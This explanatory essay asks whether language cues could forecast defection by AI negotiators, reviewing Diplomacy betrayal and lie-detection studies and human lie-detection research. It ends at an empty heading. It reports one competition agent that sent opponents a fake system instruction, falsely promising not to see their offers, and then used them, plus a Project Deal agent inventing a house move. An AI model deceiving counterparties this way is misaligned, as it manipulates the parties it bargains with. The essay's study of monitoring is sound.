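# Can Language Cues Forecast When a Negotiating AI Is About to Defect?

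## What forecasting a defection from language involves

Diplomacy is a board game of alliances set in Europe on the eve of the First World War. Players win or lose largely by what they say to one another. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) reproduces an exchange from one online game, where players go by their countries' names. Germany and Austria had been good allies for most of the game. Germany proposed that Austria send its armies east with German support, dismantle Turkey and take out Italy, while Germany dealt with England and France. Austria called this "a perfect plan", said it would follow through, and thanked its "Bruder". Immediately afterwards, Austria invaded German territory. Germany's next message expressed surprise and regret.

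Austria's invasion was a defection, which means acting against an agreement or a cooperative understanding for one's own gain. It was also a betrayal, a narrower term, because Germany was still cooperating and did not expect it. If Germany had already withdrawn its support and prepared for an attack, the invasion would have been a defection but not a betrayal.

Austria's reply reads like a loyal ally's. A program that compared thousands of such messages might still detect a difference, perhaps slightly more cheerfulness than loyal allies usually show. A cue is a measurable feature of language, such as politeness or hedging, that is more frequent before or during deception. Niculae and colleagues found cues to betrayal in messages between human players, though a program that used them did only slightly better than chance. The same approach might help people who deal with negotiating AIs, which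 are already in use.

### AI negotiators in 2026

An AI negotiator is a program, now usually built on a language model, that exchanges offers and arguments with another party on behalf of a person or company. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use such agents for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes agents that negotiate terms and close deals while companies are still working out how much authority to give them. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that Amazon now lets companies give agents a budget for certain software and skip human approval. These agents buy without negotiating, and an executive at the compliance firm Vanta told Shao that deals of seven figures and up will always have a human in the loop.

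Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives a closer view of actual bargaining. For one week in December 2025, copies of the company's Claude models haggled over the belongings of 69 employees. In the run whose deals were honored, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without going back to the employees for approval. The employees then met and swapped the goods themselves, so the agents had no opportunity to default. In Diplomacy, the player who writes the messages also writes the orders, but in commerce an agent may promise a delivery date in good faith and a warehouse may miss it. The agent's wording then contains no sign of the default.

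Agents can also fail their own side. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent agreed to pay $900. The buyer could reasonably complain, but the seller got the agreed price, so neither negotiator defected on the other.

A monitor is a program that reads a negotiator's output and raises an alarm when it predicts deception or defection. The other party to a negotiation can give its monitor only the messages. The company that runs the agent may also have its private reasoning, the text a language model writes before it answers, which its negotiating partner does not normally see. MIT Sloan describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. The overall winner relied on this kind of reasoning to work through its objectives, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before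 each negotiation. A monitor with access to that text would have much more information than one that saw only the offers.

### How Diplomacy works

Much of the evidence on language and betrayal comes from the game Diplomacy, and a few of its rules, set out in Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), explain why. Each of seven players runs one Great Power, and the first to control 18 of the 34 supply centres (provinces that each sustain one army or fleet) wins. Each turn, which researchers call a season, represents half a year, either spring or autumn. Players first talk in twos and threes, often in private. They may say anything they like, and neither their words nor their written agreements bind them. Each player then secretly writes an order for every unit, and all players reveal their orders at the same moment, so nobody can wait to see whether an ally keeps a promise before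 choosing their own move.

Players need allies because all units are equally strong and each province holds only one, so a lone attacker cannot dislodge a lone defender. But a unit can give up its own move to support another, adding one to that unit's strength. An attacker with one supporter therefore has a strength of two and beats a defender with none. The supporter can belong to a different player. If an English army in Belgium attacks a German army in the Ruhr, a French army in Burgundy can support the attack, but the French order has to name that attack.

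Orders therefore leave a machine-readable record of who helped whom and who attacked whom, which a researcher can compare with the messages that came before. In an example from the rulebook, Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia, then orders the army to hold. Germany trusts Russia and orders an army from Berlin to Prussia and a fleet from Kiel to Berlin. Because the Russian army stays in Prussia, neither German unit can move.

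A few orders are still ambiguous. For example, two allies sometimes deliberately send units into the same empty province so that they block each other and keep it empty. Niculae and colleagues do not count such collisions as hostile.

### Lies, concealed facts, broken promises and betrayals

Russia's statement about Prussia was both a lie and a broken promise. The two often occur together, but small examples show that lies, broken promises and betrayals are distinct, so a study of one may not be evidence about the others.

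A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead. The traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) is similar, but it also requires the speaker to believe they are addressing a person, which excludes lying to a robot. Studies of AI agents that bargain with each other have to drop that condition. Suppose England tells Germany that it has just turned down an alliance with France, when France never offered one. If England then supports Germany as agreed, it has lied but kept every promise it made.

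AI negotiators can also make false statements without breaking a deal. One successful agent in the competition that MIT Sloan describes sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their offers from opening to final and assuring them that it would not see the answers. It did see them and used them to bargain, so it profited from the false assurance without needing to break a deal. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog wrote that it had been busy moving into a new home. The move was invented, but the outing took place as agreed. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human online, which would make "lie" too strong a word.

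A speaker can conceal a fact without saying anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary had a date with Valentino the night before, but she answers, truthfully, that he has been ill for two weeks. On the traditional definition, Mary has misled her boyfriend without lying to him, and silence would not have been a lie either. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* also distinguishes between lying, deception and withholding information. Other writers count any withholding meant to deceive as a lie, so a study that uses their definition will find more lies in the same transcripts. Concealment also does not imply defection. Someone who sells a bicycle without mentioning its worn brakes, but hands it over at the agreed price, has still honoured the deal.

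*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of broken promises that a program can apply. A player breaks a commitment if they promise an action in a message and that action is missing from their final orders, whatever they intended. In one example, Germany agrees with England to move into Sweden, then sends the unit to Denmark to defend against France without telling England. Germany's promise may have been sincere, but Wongkamjan and colleagues still class the case as deception because England might have acted on the agreement. Under the stricter definition, Germany told no lie. A player can also break a commitment by writing the wrong order, since the rules of Diplomacy hold players to any legal order, even a mistaken one.

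Niculae and colleagues identify betrayals from players' actions, not their promises. They first look for a friendship, meaning at least two consecutive and reciprocated acts of support over at least three seasons, with no gap of more than five seasons between such acts. If the friendship ends with at least two hostile acts, the player who commits the first of them is the betrayer. If two players support each other for years without promising anything about next spring, and one then attacks and starts a war, that player has betrayed the other without lying or breaking a promise. By contrast, when Germany detoured to Denmark, it broke a promise without attacking its partner.

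Orders settle the last two of these questions but not the first. Austria's orders show that it broke its word and betrayed Germany, but not whether it had already decided to invade when it wrote its warm reply. Niculae and colleagues assume that it had, which is plausible, but if Austria changed its mind an hour after replying, the reply was sincere. Researchers who want to count lies therefore ask the players. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues organised, people marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral.

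### Forecasting and lie detection

Lie detection means judging whether a speaker believed a statement they have already made, while forecasting means estimating, before the act, whether a defection will follow. Even a perfect lie detector could forecast defections poorly. It would flag England's lie about the French offer, after which England cooperated, and pass Germany's promise about Sweden, which Germany meant when it made it but later broke.

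Part of the reason is timing. A lie exists once the speaker has told it, but a player may not yet have decided to defect when they send their last friendly message. In that case, the messages cannot contain cues to the decision, though they may still show signs of strain that make a break more likely. A forecast also needs a time limit. Only one player can win Diplomacy outright, so almost any alliance will end if the game goes on long enough. Niculae and colleagues therefore ask separately whether a friendship will end in betrayal and whether the betrayal is close. For both questions, they use only messages from before the last friendly act, when the victim still saw no reason to stop helping.

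Unlike a verdict on a past statement, a forecast can lead people to change the outcome it predicts. Niculae and colleagues remark that Germany would have struck first if it had seen the attack coming. Austria might then never have carried out its betrayal, and a correct warning would look like a false alarm in the record.

### Scoring a monitor

In a hypothetical example, a monitor reads the messages in 100 negotiations and raises 15 alarms. Ten of the negotiations end in defection.

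| | Defection followed | No defection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| No alarm | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event occurs, in this example 10 of 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 6 of 15, or 0.40. Recall is the share of real cases that the alarm catches, here 6 of 10, or 0.60. A monitor can usually improve either precision or recall by accepting a lower value of the other. If it raised an alarm in every case, its recall would rise to 1 and its precision would fall to 0.10.

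Plain accuracy is misleading with figures like these. The monitor is right in 87 cases out of 100, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right in 90 and would be useless. Researchers therefore often report one of two other scores. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × (0.40 × 0.60) / (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48

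The Matthews correlation measures the agreement between prediction and outcome using all four inner cells of the table. It multiplies the two kinds of correct answer, subtracts the product of the two kinds of error, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

(6 × 81 − 9 × 4) / √(15 × 85 × 10 × 90) = 0.42

A perfect predictor scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0. A program that never raises an alarm and one that always does both score 0 by convention, although always raising an alarm gives an F1 score of 0.18.

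These measures also apply to the tools researchers use to establish what happened. Wongkamjan and colleagues use a program that finds broken commitments by comparing messages with orders after the fact. This is easier than forecasting, yet the program had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.71. About half of its reports of broken promises are wrong, mostly because it misreads the English or can check only commitments to single moves. A forecaster trained on those labels would also learn the mistakes.

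The base rate largely determines how many alarms will be false, and it depends on what a study counts. *Should I Trust You? (2025)* uses twelve Diplomacy games whose players labelled their own lies. In a sample of 1,000 messages from these games, 80 (8%) were lies of any kind. Lies about moves, the kind closest to a coming defection, made up less than 1.7% of all messages.

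## What the records of human Diplomacy games show

Most of the evidence on how people write before they turn on an ally comes from two sets of online Diplomacy games. Niculae and colleagues assembled the first set from old game logs and used the players' orders to work out who had betrayed whom. For the second, a team that included two of the same researchers organised new games and asked players to mark their own lies. Only the first study tried to forecast betrayals, while the second tried to detect lies.

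### How the 2015 study found its betrayals

Niculae and colleagues took their logs from two websites. They removed unfinished and non-standard games, along with messages to and from administrators, and kept 249 games with 145,000 messages between players. A season of online Diplomacy lasts nine days on average, so players have time to compose their messages. More than half of the messages with at least one full sentence have five or more sentences.

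The researchers then classified each pair of players by their orders. They counted supporting the other player's unit as friendly, and invading the other player's territory or supporting that player's enemy as hostile. The games contained 250 betrayals, or about one per game, under the definition given earlier (an established, mutual friendship that ends with at least two hostile acts).

A program could predict some betrayals without reading the players' messages. The chance that a friendship would end was 35% after two seasons but only 23% for pairs who had helped each other for ten or more, so counting seasons was enough to beat random guessing. To prevent this, Niculae and colleagues paired each betrayal with the most similar friendship that never ended in an attack, matching them on the length of the friendship and how far the game had progressed. This gave them 500 friendships, half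 of which ended in betrayal.

Matching on two numbers doesn't remove other differences. A player who is winning may write cheerfully because the game is going well, and may also be in a good position to attack a neighbour. Cheerfulness would then accompany betrayal without revealing any intention, and a monitor that could see the board might learn nothing from it. Niculae and colleagues deliberately left the board out because they wanted to understand the language, not to build the best possible forecaster. Their results therefore can't show how much the messages add to what a monitor could learn from the board.

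### How betrayers and victims write

The researchers analysed messages sent before the last friendly act. One program labelled each sentence as positive, neutral or negative, and another scored each message's politeness from 0 to 1. The researchers used word lists to find claims ("I believe"), reasons ("because"), expressions of opinion, planning ("next", "thereafter"), and connecting words that mark comparisons ("as much as"), consequences ("thus") or alternatives ("rather"). They also counted requests, messages, sentences and words.

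The two players resembled each other on the main measures in friendships that lasted, but not in those that ended in betrayal. The eventual betrayer wrote a larger share of positive sentences than the victim, and than a player in a matched friendship that lasted. The victim used more planning words, and the two sent unequal numbers of messages. Expressions of opinion made no significant difference.

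These findings are not equally solid. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if no real difference exists, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. It was 0.008 for the imbalance in positive sentiment, 0.03 for planning and 0.09 for politeness. With more than a dozen features tested, there is roughly an even chance that at least one falls below 0.05 by luck. The result for positive sentiment is therefore fairly convincing, the one for planning is weaker, and the one for politeness could easily be noise. Politeness still got press coverage, including a New York magazine article called "Here's a Good Reason to Be Wary of Overly Polite People", which is listed on the researchers' summary page, *Curse your sudden but inevitable betrayal!* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015).

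The language also changes over time, which the averages don't show. According to *Curse your sudden but inevitable betrayal!*, betrayers and victims write alike when the betrayal is four or more seasons away, perhaps because the betrayer has not yet thought of it. Later, the betrayer is more polite than the victim. In the last season of apparent friendship, the betrayer suddenly becomes more positive and less polite, while the victim becomes more polite and makes more requests.

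A player can become warmer and ruder at once because the two scores cover different sets of sentences. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2016) note in *Diplomacy Betrayal Dataset* that the politeness score applies only to requests, while the sentiment program labels every sentence. A player who wrote "Wonderful plan, I'm delighted! Now move to Tyrolia" would probably score high on positive sentiment and low on politeness.

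It is less clear why betrayers would write this way, and none of the explanations below has been tested. Niculae and colleagues speculate that the extra cheerfulness is overcompensation for the coming attack. They suggest two explanations for the politeness: the betrayer may have planned the attack in advance and used politeness to deceive, or the victim's impolite requests may have made the alliance less valuable and hastened its end. The first explains why betrayers are polite early on, but not why they stop just when they most need to seem loyal. The second fits the earlier seasons, when victims were less polite than betrayers, but victims have become the more polite ones by the last season, so any harm to the alliance would have to be delayed. A simpler possibility is that players who are about to attack no longer need favours, so they take less care in how they ask for them.

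### Forecasting whether a friendship will end in betrayal

Niculae and colleagues used logistic regression to test whether the cues could predict betrayal. This standard method gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. For each season, the program used the features of the messages two allies had exchanged to predict whether their friendship would end in betrayal. The data contained 663 seasons from friendships that ended in betrayal and 712 from friendships that lasted.

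The researchers divided the data into five parts, trained the program on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They kept all the seasons of a game in the same part, so the program could not score better by recognising a game it had seen in training.

The program predicted 57% of seasons correctly. Always predicting a lasting friendship would have been correct for 712 of 1,375 seasons, or 52%, so using the language cues would give about 50 more correct predictions per 1,000 seasons. The Matthews correlation was 0.14. Both results were significantly better than chance, but they may be slightly too high because the researchers used the same five-part procedure to choose the program's settings and to score it.

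Science News' *A few key signs betray betrayal* (2015) reported that the program "could peg future betrayal 57 percent of the time". The figure is the share of all seasons that the program judged correctly, including those from friendships that lasted, though readers could easily take it to be the share of betrayals that the program foresaw.

The task was also harder than necessary because every season of a friendship that ended in betrayal counted as a betrayal season, even one several years before the attack, when betrayers and victims still wrote alike.

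### Forecasting when the betrayal will come

In a second test, Niculae and colleagues used only friendships that ended in betrayal and had lasted at least four seasons. The program had to distinguish the season just before the last friendly act from all the earlier ones. Only 14% of seasons were of the first kind. The best version achieved an F1 score of 0.31 and a Matthews correlation of 0.17, again significantly better than chance.

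An F1 score of 0.31 is less impressive than it may look. A program that raised an alarm in every season would catch every imminent betrayal, for a recall of 1, and 14% of its alarms would be correct:

F1 = 2 × (0.14 × 1) / (0.14 + 1) ≈ 0.25

So the program scored only about 0.06 higher than one that always raises an alarm. The Matthews correlation is more informative here because it gives such a program a score of 0.

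The paper does not give precision and recall separately, but the two published scores narrow them down. Suppose 14 seasons out of 100 come just before a betrayal. A program that flagged 25 seasons and was right about 6 would have almost exactly the published scores, as would one that flagged 50 and was right about 10. The first program would miss more than half of the imminent betrayals, and 24% of its alarms would be correct. The second would catch most of them, but only 20% of its alarms would be correct. If a program flagged seasons at random, 14% of its alarms would be correct.

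Niculae and colleagues also report that 39% of the false alarms came within two seasons of the last friendly act, and they suggest that the warning signs sometimes appear a little early. They may be right, but the figure is weak evidence, because false alarms scattered at random would fall in that window about a third of the time. If one season in seven is the last, the average friendship has six earlier seasons, and two of them are within two seasons of the end.

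The test also included only friendships that were known to end in betrayal. A real monitor would have to watch alliances that last as well, and any alarm about those would be false.

### Which cues come from the victim

The two forecasts relied on different people's messages. The table lists the cues that each program used, according to the slides for Niculae and colleagues' conference talk.

| Forecast | Cues that make betrayal more likely | Cues that make betrayal less likely |
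|---|---|---|
| Will this friendship end in betrayal? | From the betrayer: positive sentiment, more sentences | From the betrayer: words for alternatives, comparisons and consequences; more words; planning; negative sentiment |
| Is the betrayal imminent? | From the victim: words for comparisons, consequences and alternatives; positive sentiment; planning; requests | From the betrayer: claims; politeness; opinions; more sentences; words for consequences, alternatives and comparisons |

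Every useful cue for the first question came from the betrayer. For the second question, the cues that raised the predicted risk of betrayal all came from the victim, and the betrayer's messages helped only through what they lacked. Betrayers became more cheerful on average in the last season, but this was not among the useful cues.

The second row describes a conversation in which one ally plans, asks and explains while the other says less and less. The slides compare this to a pattern psychologists have observed in couples before divorce, where one partner makes demands and the other withdraws. Niculae and colleagues write that victims become "less eloquent than betrayers" as the end approaches, but the weights suggest the opposite. Connecting words make the model more likely to predict betrayal when the victim uses them and less likely when the betrayer does.

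Victims do not know what is coming, so their messages can't reveal an intention to betray. The program is more likely picking up the condition of the alliance. Heavy planning by one player may be a sign that the other has stopped contributing, or it may drive the other away. Science News points out that the data can't establish cause and effect, and that a victim's constant planning may have come across as bossy. Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the asymmetry between the two players matters more than any single clue.

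A program that monitored a negotiating AI and was modelled on the timing forecast would have to read both sides of the conversation, and most of its warning signs would come from the messages of the party it was protecting. If that party were also an AI, and its style stayed the same when its partner became less friendly, those signs might not appear at all.

### Whether the program beat the players

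Niculae and colleagues say that their program anticipated betrayal better than the human players did, but this comparison is much less informative than it sounds. Steele (2015) repeated the claim for a wider audience in *Language analysis predicts a coming betrayal*, writing that humans are poor at noticing the clues but computer analysis can detect them.

The researchers inferred players' expectations from their orders rather than asking them. They assumed that a player who was still supporting an ally expected no betrayal, and they included only friendships in which both players had supported each other. Every player therefore receives the same prediction, "no betrayal", in every season. That prediction is correct for all 712 seasons from lasting friendships and wrong for all 663 from friendships that ended in betrayal, so the players have an accuracy of 52% and a Matthews correlation of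 0. On the timing task, their F1 score is 0. The researchers acknowledge that the players are at chance "by virtue of how the dataset is constructed".

The records don't identify players who saw a betrayal coming. Suppose Turkey notices that Russia has become evasive and moves an army to guard the border. Russia decides an attack would fail, and the alliance continues. In the data, this appears as a lasting friendship, with no sign of Turkey's suspicion. If Turkey attacks first instead, the records show a betrayal by Turkey.

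This could greatly distort the comparison. Suppose players plan 100 betrayals and their intended victims foresee and prevent 60. The study counts only the other 40 as betrayals. If a program detects 20 of those, it appears to beat the victims by 20 to 0, although the intended victims foresaw 60 of the original 100 and nobody knows how many of those 60 the program would have detected. The real number of prevented betrayals is unknown, so the true comparison could favour either side.

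Supporting an ally also doesn't reliably show that a player trusts them. A player with enemies on two borders may strongly suspect an ally of planning to betray them but keep helping because breaking the alliance would be worse.

The records still support the narrower claim that the messages contained some information about betrayals the victims had failed to prevent, and that a simple program could extract a little of it. This would be useful even if players were excellent judges overall, because they need help with the cases they miss.

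The selection may also make the cues look weaker than they are. If a betrayer's messages revealed the plan, the victim would probably act on them and the case would drop out of the study, leaving the better-disguised attempts. The researchers similarly told Steele that betrayals could not happen if there were a working recipe for avoiding them.

### Games in which players marked their own lies

A fair test of human judgment has to record what people think before they know the outcome, as Peskov, Cheng and colleagues did in *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020). They recruited Diplomacy players, from committed beginners to veterans of more than 100 tournament games, and ran 12 games in which all messages went through a bot. The bot held each message until the sender had marked it as truthful or as a lie. The receiver then marked whether it seemed truthful. The games produced 17,289 messages, most of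 them labeled by both sender and receiver.

Players had to label a message as either truth or a lie, and a long message that mixed the two counted as a lie. They earned at least $40 for finishing a game, $24 for winning it, and $10 for telling the most lies that others believed. The researchers describe no bonus for catching a lie, although believing one could make a player lose the game.

The labels capture deception that nobody could identify from the orders. In one game, Italy wrote to Germany, "I have a reputation in this hobby for being sincere." Italy marked the message as a lie, but Germany marked it as true. Later in the game, the remaining players agreed to a draw, and Italy privately assured each of them that it would go along. They believed this despite Italy's record, and Italy then attacked.

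These labels record lies, though, which are at best a rough guide to when a betrayal will happen. *Diplomacy* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), the web page that distributes the data, includes a short exchange in which Russia offers Turkey an alliance in spring 1901 and agrees to keep both sides' units out of the Black Sea. Russia marked both messages as lies, and Turkey believed both. Every later message from Russia is labelled "true", including one from 1905 that apologises for having stabbed Turkey earlier, so the labels do not show when the stab happened.

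Lies were rare. In the nine games used to train the programs, senders marked 591 of 13,132 messages as lies, or 4.5%. Receivers suspected 566 messages, but often the wrong ones. The two games set aside for the final test had a higher rate of lies, 207 in 2,475 messages, or 8.4%.

The researchers tried several programs on the test games. The best was a neural network that processed each message and the earlier conversation, along with data on which of the two players was ahead and by how many supply centres. The following table shows how well it and the receiving players detected the 207 lies.

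| | Program caught the lie | Program missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player caught the lie | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| Player missed it | 28 | 137 | 165 |
| Total | 38 | 169 | 207 |

Players caught only 20% of the lies, and the program did about as well at 18%. This is a much better comparison than the one from 2015 because the players and the program classified the same messages, and the players recorded their own judgments. About two thirds of the lies got past both the players and the program.

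The paper also contains the sentence "Humans spot 88.3% of lies", which can't be right if players caught 42 of 207. The other published figures suggest where the number came from. Peskov and colleagues give the players an F1 score of 0.225 for lies. The F1 score equals twice the number of correct alarms divided by the sum of all alarms and all real cases, so the players must have flagged about 166 messages:

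2 × 42 / (166 + 207) ≈ 0.225

Of those 166 alarms, 42 were correct and 124 were false. The players therefore judged 42 lies and 2,144 true messages correctly, or 2,186 of 2,475 messages (88.3%). The figure is almost certainly their accuracy on all messages. Someone who believed every message would have been right 91.6% of the time.

The players did better than chance at spotting lies. About a quarter of the messages they flagged as lies really were lies, three times the share among all messages in the test games. But they flagged few messages, which fits the tendency to believe others seen in laboratory experiments on lie detection.

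Players and the program also caught mostly different lies. They had 10 in common, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Together they caught 70, or about a third of all the lies, although anyone who acted on both sets of alarms would also have to deal with the false alarms from both. The difference makes sense, since players could check a story with a third party and the program could not, while the program was better at catching lies that came with long apologies or vague promises of lasting alliance. Both did best when the liar made a specific offer. Half of the lies that both caught contain the word "support".

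The weights that a simpler program gave to individual words suggest some of what separates lies from true messages. Words that profess sincerity, like "sincerely" and "frankly", were associated with lies, while "dude" and "man" were associated with the truth. Messages that mentioned Budapest or Sevastopol, which players often fight over, were also more likely to be lies than messages about Berlin, which is usually secure. These place names reflect where players have reasons to lie, so learning them may be useful in Diplomacy but would not help in a negotiation about delivery dates.

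### How the 2015 word lists did on the new games

Peskov and colleagues also tested a program that used only the word lists from the 2015 study. They report its macro F1 score, the average of its F1 scores for lies and for true messages.

| Method | Macro F1 on the test games |
|---|---|
| Call every message true | 0.478 |
| 2015 word lists | 0.528 |
| All individual words | 0.543 |
| Best neural network | 0.572 |
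| Players | 0.581 |

The 2015 word lists scored higher than calling every message true, but that is easy to do because a program that never flags a message scores 0 on half of the average. A program that flagged 8.4% of messages at random would score about 0.50, and the lists scored less than 0.03 above that. A program that used every word in the messages did better than the lists.

This was only a partial test of the earlier findings. The lists cover claims, reasons, opinions, planning and connecting words, but leave out politeness and positive sentiment, which was the best-supported cue in the 2015 study. That study also compared whole seasons of conversation between established allies, some of whom later attacked, while the 2020 study looked at whether a single message was a lie, regardless of who sent it or what happened next. A cue that is useful for one purpose could therefore be useless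 for the other.

The 2015 and 2020 studies overlap slightly in their details. Words that introduce alternatives or additions, such as "instead" and "additionally", were less common in future betrayers' messages in the 2015 study and in lies in the 2020 study. Expressions of opinion were more common in lies but did not distinguish betrayers from loyal allies.

### Later work on the same games

Researchers have repeatedly used the 2020 games to test new lie detectors, including the one in *Should I Trust You?*, which draws on more than the wording of messages. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024) uses 915 messages sent to or from the winner of one of the test games. The players' F1 score for lies on these messages was 0.247, and the 2020 neural network's was 0.318. Over both test games, however, the network caught slightly fewer lies than the players did. Each game contains so few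 lies that the choice of game can change whether the network or the players do better.

Lie detection has improved only modestly since 2020, and none of this work forecasts betrayal. *PU-Lie* (2025) combines an existing language model with features of the wording and the game, and treats messages that nobody marked as lies as unlabelled rather than true. It reaches a macro F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.57 for the best program of 2020 and 0.58 for the players. The paper also tested several more elaborate designs, which scored between 0.49 and 0.55.

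Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2015 forecasts either, and the available data make one difficult. To protect players' privacy, Niculae and colleagues withheld the messages and released only counts, scores and lists of selected words in random order for each one. Other researchers can check the original statistics, but they can't test whether a modern language model would forecast better from the conversations. The 2020 games come with their full text, and the players reported afterwards whom they had betrayed. But there are only twelve games, and they contain about a dozen betrayals by the 2015 definition if such betrayals are as common there as in the older games.

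## How well people and programs detect lies in experiments

In Peskov and colleagues' Diplomacy study, players caught only about a fifth of the lies that other players told them. The game might make lies harder to catch, since a player has dozens of messages to read and can't follow up every suspicion, but people also do poorly in the much simpler lie-detection tests that psychologists have run since the 1940s.

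### Strangers judging strangers

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) is the standard summary of this research. It is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, and covers 206 documents, a third of them unpublished, in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 messages from 4,435 speakers. In a typical experiment, 16 speakers each made one statement lasting just under a minute, and half the statements were lies. About 40 people, usually students, then labelled each statement as a lie or the truth. The judges did not know the speakers, had no training or equipment, and had to decide immediately.

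On average, participants judged 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies.

This result varies little from study to study. Of the 292 groups of judges who gave lie-or-truth answers, fewer than one in seven were right more than 60% of the time, and the best group reached 73%. Bond and DePaulo attribute the occasional high score to chance, because the extreme results came from studies with few judgments.

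Experts whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, were no better than ordinary people at detecting them. In nineteen studies that gave both groups the same statements, the difference in accuracy was close to zero and slightly favoured the ordinary people. Across the wider literature, experts believed 52% of statements and others 56%, but greater suspicion doesn't improve accuracy if it leads experts to doubt more honest people as well as more liars. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* describes a later meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, covering 247 groups of people judging truthfulness, which found no meaningful differences between individuals in how well they could tell lies from truths.

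A few conditions slightly affected how well judges detected lies, and some of them matter for a monitor that can only read. Judges who read transcripts did about as well as those who heard the speaker, and better than those who watched silent video, so people seem to lose little by having only the words. Lies were harder to detect when the speaker had time to prepare, as a negotiator who writes messages usually does. Judges were right 56% of the time when they had already seen or heard the speaker, and 52% when they had not.

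### How the share of lies changes the score

Truth bias is people's tendency to believe what they hear, whether or not it is true. The communication researcher Timothy Levine built truth-default theory around it. According to the theory, people normally presume that a statement is true, without considering whether it is, until something prompts them to suspect a lie. This works well because most people are honest most of the time. David Markowitz, who studies deception at Michigan State University, said in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) that constant doubt would take much effort and strain relationships.

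Truth bias also means that a judge's measured accuracy depends on how many lies the experimenter includes. Using Bond and DePaulo's averages:

accuracy = (share of lies × 47%) + (share of truths × 61%)

The table compares the average judge with someone who believes everything.

| Share of statements that are lies | Average judge | Someone who believes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 100% |
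| 10% | 60% | 90% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 90% | 48% | 10% |
| 100% | 47% | 0% |

In Levine's theory, this is the veracity effect. Almost all the experiments belong in the middle row, since 343 of Bond and DePaulo's 384 groups judged equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines their data in light of this even split. Outside the laboratory, where lies are usually much rarer, a judge who believed every statement would miss every lie but still be right far more often than the average judge, who believes some statements and doubts others.

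The calculation assumes that judges are equally suspicious however common lies are, which is unlikely. People are more suspicious of a used-car dealer than of a librarian. Bond and DePaulo point out that liars also adapt, and should prefer to lie where their targets are most trusting.

### Why lying might change what people say

Lying may take more mental effort than telling the truth. A liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent with what the listener already knows, and remember it later. Some interviewers try to exploit this by making the task harder, for example by asking for the events in reverse order. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of 71% accuracy for these interviews, compared with 56% for ordinary ones.

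Emotion could also give a liar away. In the late 1960s, the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen argued that liars have to hide both the feelings they are lying about and their guilt, anxiety or shame at lying, and that some of this emotion "leaks". Trying to prevent leaks might also expose a liar, if watching every word makes them sound stiff or rehearsed.

None of these effects has to occur. Bond and DePaulo note that some everyday lies are told so often that they take less effort than a strictly accurate answer. They also argue that people hold a double standard, imagining other liars as tormented but seeing their own lies as small, practical necessities and feeling little guilt about them. An honest person who is afraid of not being believed may look as anxious as the imagined liar.

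*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) pooled 1,338 estimates of how 158 possible cues differed between liars and truth tellers. Liars were less forthcoming in some ways, told less convincing stories, seemed more tense and made a more negative impression. Their stories also contained fewer ordinary imperfections and unusual details, which fits the idea that liars control themselves too carefully. But many cues had little or no visible link to lying. The differences were larger when speakers had a strong reason to succeed, especially if their identity was at stake rather than money.

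Even the stronger cues may be weaker than they appear. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used simulated experiments to show how a literature of small studies can exaggerate them. Suppose the true difference between liars and truth tellers on a cue is 0.1 standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary). With 20 liars and 20 truth tellers, a difference has to be at least 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate of this cue will be more than six times too large. Averaging the published estimates doesn't correct the error, because the studies that found smaller differences are missing. Luke argues that many of the large effects reported for cues could have arisen this way, partly because some cues have been measured only a few times.

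Computers can at least count cues consistently. Hauch and colleagues (2015), in *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?*, pooled studies in which software counted features of language, often by looking words up in lists, as Niculae and colleagues did for some of their cues. Loconte and colleagues put the average difference between lies and truthful statements at 0.26 standard deviations and convert it into accuracy. If a cue follows a bell curve and half of the statements are lies, a judge does best by setting a cutoff halfway between the average for lies and the average for truthful statements. With a difference of 0.26, that judge would be right 55% of the time.

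This is almost the same as the accuracy of unaided people. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared two explanations in an old argument about why people do so badly: they may rely on the wrong cues, or there may be few good cues to rely on. People do hold some mistaken beliefs about cues. Levine (2018) notes that people all over the world think liars avoid eye contact. But if a computer that measures a typical cue perfectly is right only 55% of the time, teaching people to look for that cue can't help them much.

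### Programs that combine many cues

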